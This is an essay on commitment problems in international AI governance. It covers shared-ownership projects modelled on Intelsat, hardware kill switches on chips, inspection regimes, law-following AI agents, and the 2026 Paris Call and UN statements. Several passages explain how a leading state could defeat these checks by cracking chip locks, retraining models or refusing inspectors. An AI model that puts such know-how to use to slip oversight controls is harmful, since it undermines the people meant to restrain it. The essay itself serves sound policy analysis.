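Suppose two equally strong states share an offshore oil field that will yield $10 billion a year for ten years. They agree to split the oil evenly, so each is due $50 billion, ignoring interest. After the first year, new weapons will let one of them, the leader, take nine tenths of the oil at almost no cost. The leader promises to keep taking half, but both states know that breaking the promise would earn it an extra $4 billion a year.

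The neighbour therefore expects $5 billion in the first year and $1 billion in each of the other nine, a total of $14 billion. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole field, and that chance is worth $50 billion on average. Even if the war costs it $10 billion, it can expect to gain $40 billion, so it attacks. The leader could offer it all the oil from the first year, but that would raise the neighbour's total only to $19 billion.

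A slower shift would leave room for a deal, which is why the speed of AI progress matters so much here. If the new weapons were six years away, the leader could give its neighbour $6 billion a year until then. With another $1 billion in each of the last four years, the neighbour would get $40 billion in total, as much as it expected from fighting.

The problem hurts the leader too. If the war also costs it $10 billion, it expects $40 billion from fighting, compared with $50 billion from a reliable even split. Before the shift it would gladly bind itself to that split, even though it would want to be released afterwards.

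The even split can last only if someone is able to impose a penalty of more than $4 billion a year on the leader after the shift. If there is only a 50% chance that the penalty will be imposed, it must exceed $8 billion. The leader's own courts could impose it, as could an ally whose help the leader still needed. Alternatively, the leader could prevent the shift by giving its neighbour the same weapons.

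A leading state wants its neighbour to believe its promises only because the neighbour could start a war. It would lose nothing if Trinidad, which poses no such threat, distrusted it. Ikenberry's bargain, in which a leader accepts limits in return for cooperation, has the same weakness because it works only if the leader wants the cooperation.

An American commitment to Britain over the atomic bomb lasted less than five years. In August 1943, as British scientists prepared to join the American project, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed in Quebec that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Three years later Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Senator McMahon, the law's main author, said afterwards that he hadn't known about the agreement. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto in exchange for some technical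 information. It needed American aid at the time, though it still had a share in the Belgian Congo's uranium, most of which went to the United States under the new deal. Close cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

No one could enforce the British veto once the leading state's advantage was complete. Several proposals for AI try to avoid this problem.

### Shared ownership

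One proposal is to build the most powerful AI in a project that several countries own. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) suggests modeling such a project on Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under American leadership, and members had votes roughly in proportion to what they invested. The American member, the company Comsat, began with 61 percent. An agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 percent of the votes on the governing board.

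This arrangement would let the United States keep a leading role and still move quickly, while giving its partners a share of the profits and less reason to build a rival system. The voting rules could also restrain it. If it held 52 percent of the votes and releasing a new model required two-thirds, it would need support from partners holding about another 15 percent.

But Intelsat's members had leverage besides their votes, because foreign telephone authorities controlled ground stations that Comsat needed to run the network. A satellite call from New York to Paris, for example, needed a station in France. Even so, President Reagan decided in 1984 that American companies could launch satellites to compete with Intelsat, and the organization could not stop him.

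Unlike an international satellite network, a finished AI model can run without facilities in other countries. If American officials copied the model and left a joint project, their partners would keep their shares and votes but could not switch off a data centre in Texas that ran the copy. The project could spread its data centres among the members and encrypt the model so that several governments had to unlock it together. That would make theft more difficult and easier to notice, but the American engineers could probably rebuild the model from what they had learned.

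Shared ownership also leaves out everyone who isn't a member. A group of rich countries could vote fairly among themselves on what to do to Venezuela, which would have no vote.

### Keys to the chips

Dividing control of computing power would give other countries something to withhold even after the model was finished, because a model can't run without chips. The simplest way is to put many of the chips in other countries, and a more ambitious way is to build the control into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that would check whether a chip's owner was following agreed rules.

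Suppose each chip ran for only 30 days without a new code, and any three of five governments, including the leader's, could issue the code. If the leader attacked a neighbour and three of the other four governments withheld consent, its chips would stop within a month. Those governments would only have to do nothing, which is an advantage over ordinary sanctions, where governments often fail to punish a powerful state because none wants to act first.

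Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, objected to kill switches in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The company has an interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the worry is reasonable. Three governments could also abuse their power by threatening to shut down the leader's hospitals during a trade dispute.

The bigger difficulty is that the leader would have the chips in its own buildings. A state with far better AI than anyone else might defeat the lock, or build new chips without one. If that took three years, its partners could threaten it with up to three years of lost computing. The threat would weaken with every unlocked chip the leader made in secret, so its partners would need to know what its factories were producing.

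### Inspectors

Inspectors can't punish a state, but they can warn other governments while punishment is still possible. If the leader needs three years to replace its locked chips and inspectors notice after six months, other governments have two and a half years to respond. A warning that came only after the work was finished would be of little use.

The United States has accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, for thirteen years. Americans did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. Each side put up with the other's inspectors because it wanted to keep its own in place.

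Without that kind of exchange, a strong state tends to keep a way out. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. A state with a complete lead in AI could also refuse inspections. Others would learn something from the refusal, but by then nobody could do much with that knowledge.

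### Machines that refuse

The remaining proposal would build the restraint into the AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend a version of it as a safeguard against coups. The basic idea goes back at least to the seventeenth century. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's later book on self-binding, quotes the philosopher Baruch Spinoza on how a king could be subject to his own laws. Spinoza thought that ministers who refused an illegal command were still obeying the king, because the fundamental laws were his permanent orders. Ulysses's crew obeyed him in the same way when they ignored his pleas to untie him.

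Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter similarly propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for insist. At a minimum, the agents would obey the core of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law out of loyalty to a boss. A human official may refuse a criminal order because he fears prison, but an AI system has no such fear and may comply unless its designers give it another reason to refuse. Punishing its user afterwards may not work if he has legal immunity or has already seized power.

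If the leading state's army consisted largely of AI systems that wouldn't carry out an unlawful attack, the restraint could last after every rival had become helpless. Unlike votes or chip licences, this safeguard wouldn't require any foreign government to be strong, so it is the most promising of these designs when judged by who could enforce a promise after the shift in power.

It has serious weaknesses, though, starting with who decides what is illegal. If the models deferred to the president's lawyers, a memo like the one that redefined torture in 2002 could authorize almost anything. If they relied on their own reading of the law, they would have great power over elected officials. The government could also retrain the models. South Africa's government had to find new senators and judges to get its way, but a government that controlled training could change every copy of a model at once.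 Inspectors could compare the models in use with an approved version, but only on computers they knew about.

*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay on the politics of self-binding, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up or the one who later demands to be released. The choice is easy in the story because the second Ulysses is under a spell, but a new government that wants to change an old policy may simply have won an election. The agents O'Keefe and colleagues describe would presumably follow the law as it stood, so if Congress properly repealed a ban on attacking foreign power grids, they would stop refusing to carry out such attacks.

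That is the right answer for a democracy, but it brings back Hobbes's problem. Law-following AI would hold a president to the laws of the United States without holding the United States to anything it had promised Denmark. It would protect outsiders only if the law already protected them and the United States could not change that law without someone else's consent. The American government says its boat strikes are lawful, and an AI system that accepted this would have carried them out.

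### What governments promised in 2026

Actual commitments are much weaker than any of these designs. On November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, and others joined later. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

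Signatories to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promise to develop common methods for evaluating advanced models, publish results that aren't sensitive and share warnings about serious incidents. Companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and build ways to shut their models down. National authorities will oversee compliance with safety standards that they set or recognize themselves.

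The declaration specifies no consequences for a signatory that breaks it. It creates no court or inspectorate, and a government that disliked its obligations could presumably ignore them. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. One passage could help outsiders, although in it governments only recognize that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If they turned this into a right to sue, a foreign victim could start a case that a company's home government might not be able to stop.

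Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures and outside evaluation of advanced models, but so far he has only asked governments to begin discussing it, and he leaves office at the end of December.

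The next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about companies. He also repeated his call for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which would apply to states. But the United States and China could each veto any attempt by the Council to enforce such an agreement against them.

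In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Hobbes's objection applies almost word for word to that agreement.

The strongest proposals at the Barbados summit concerned sales. allAfrica reports that 18 national leaders had by then signed the Paris principles, and that Macron wanted companies to accept them before they could sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers of AI should be able to cut off a model's access in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

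Europe could enforce Macron's condition today, because American AI companies want European customers. Barbados probably couldn't do so alone, but it could join a larger group of buyers. Mottley's switch would stop a model from running in Barbados's own hospitals and banks, but it wouldn't stop someone else from using a model against them. Both ideas also target companies, and nothing in the Paris Call limits what a government may do to foreigners with its own AI.
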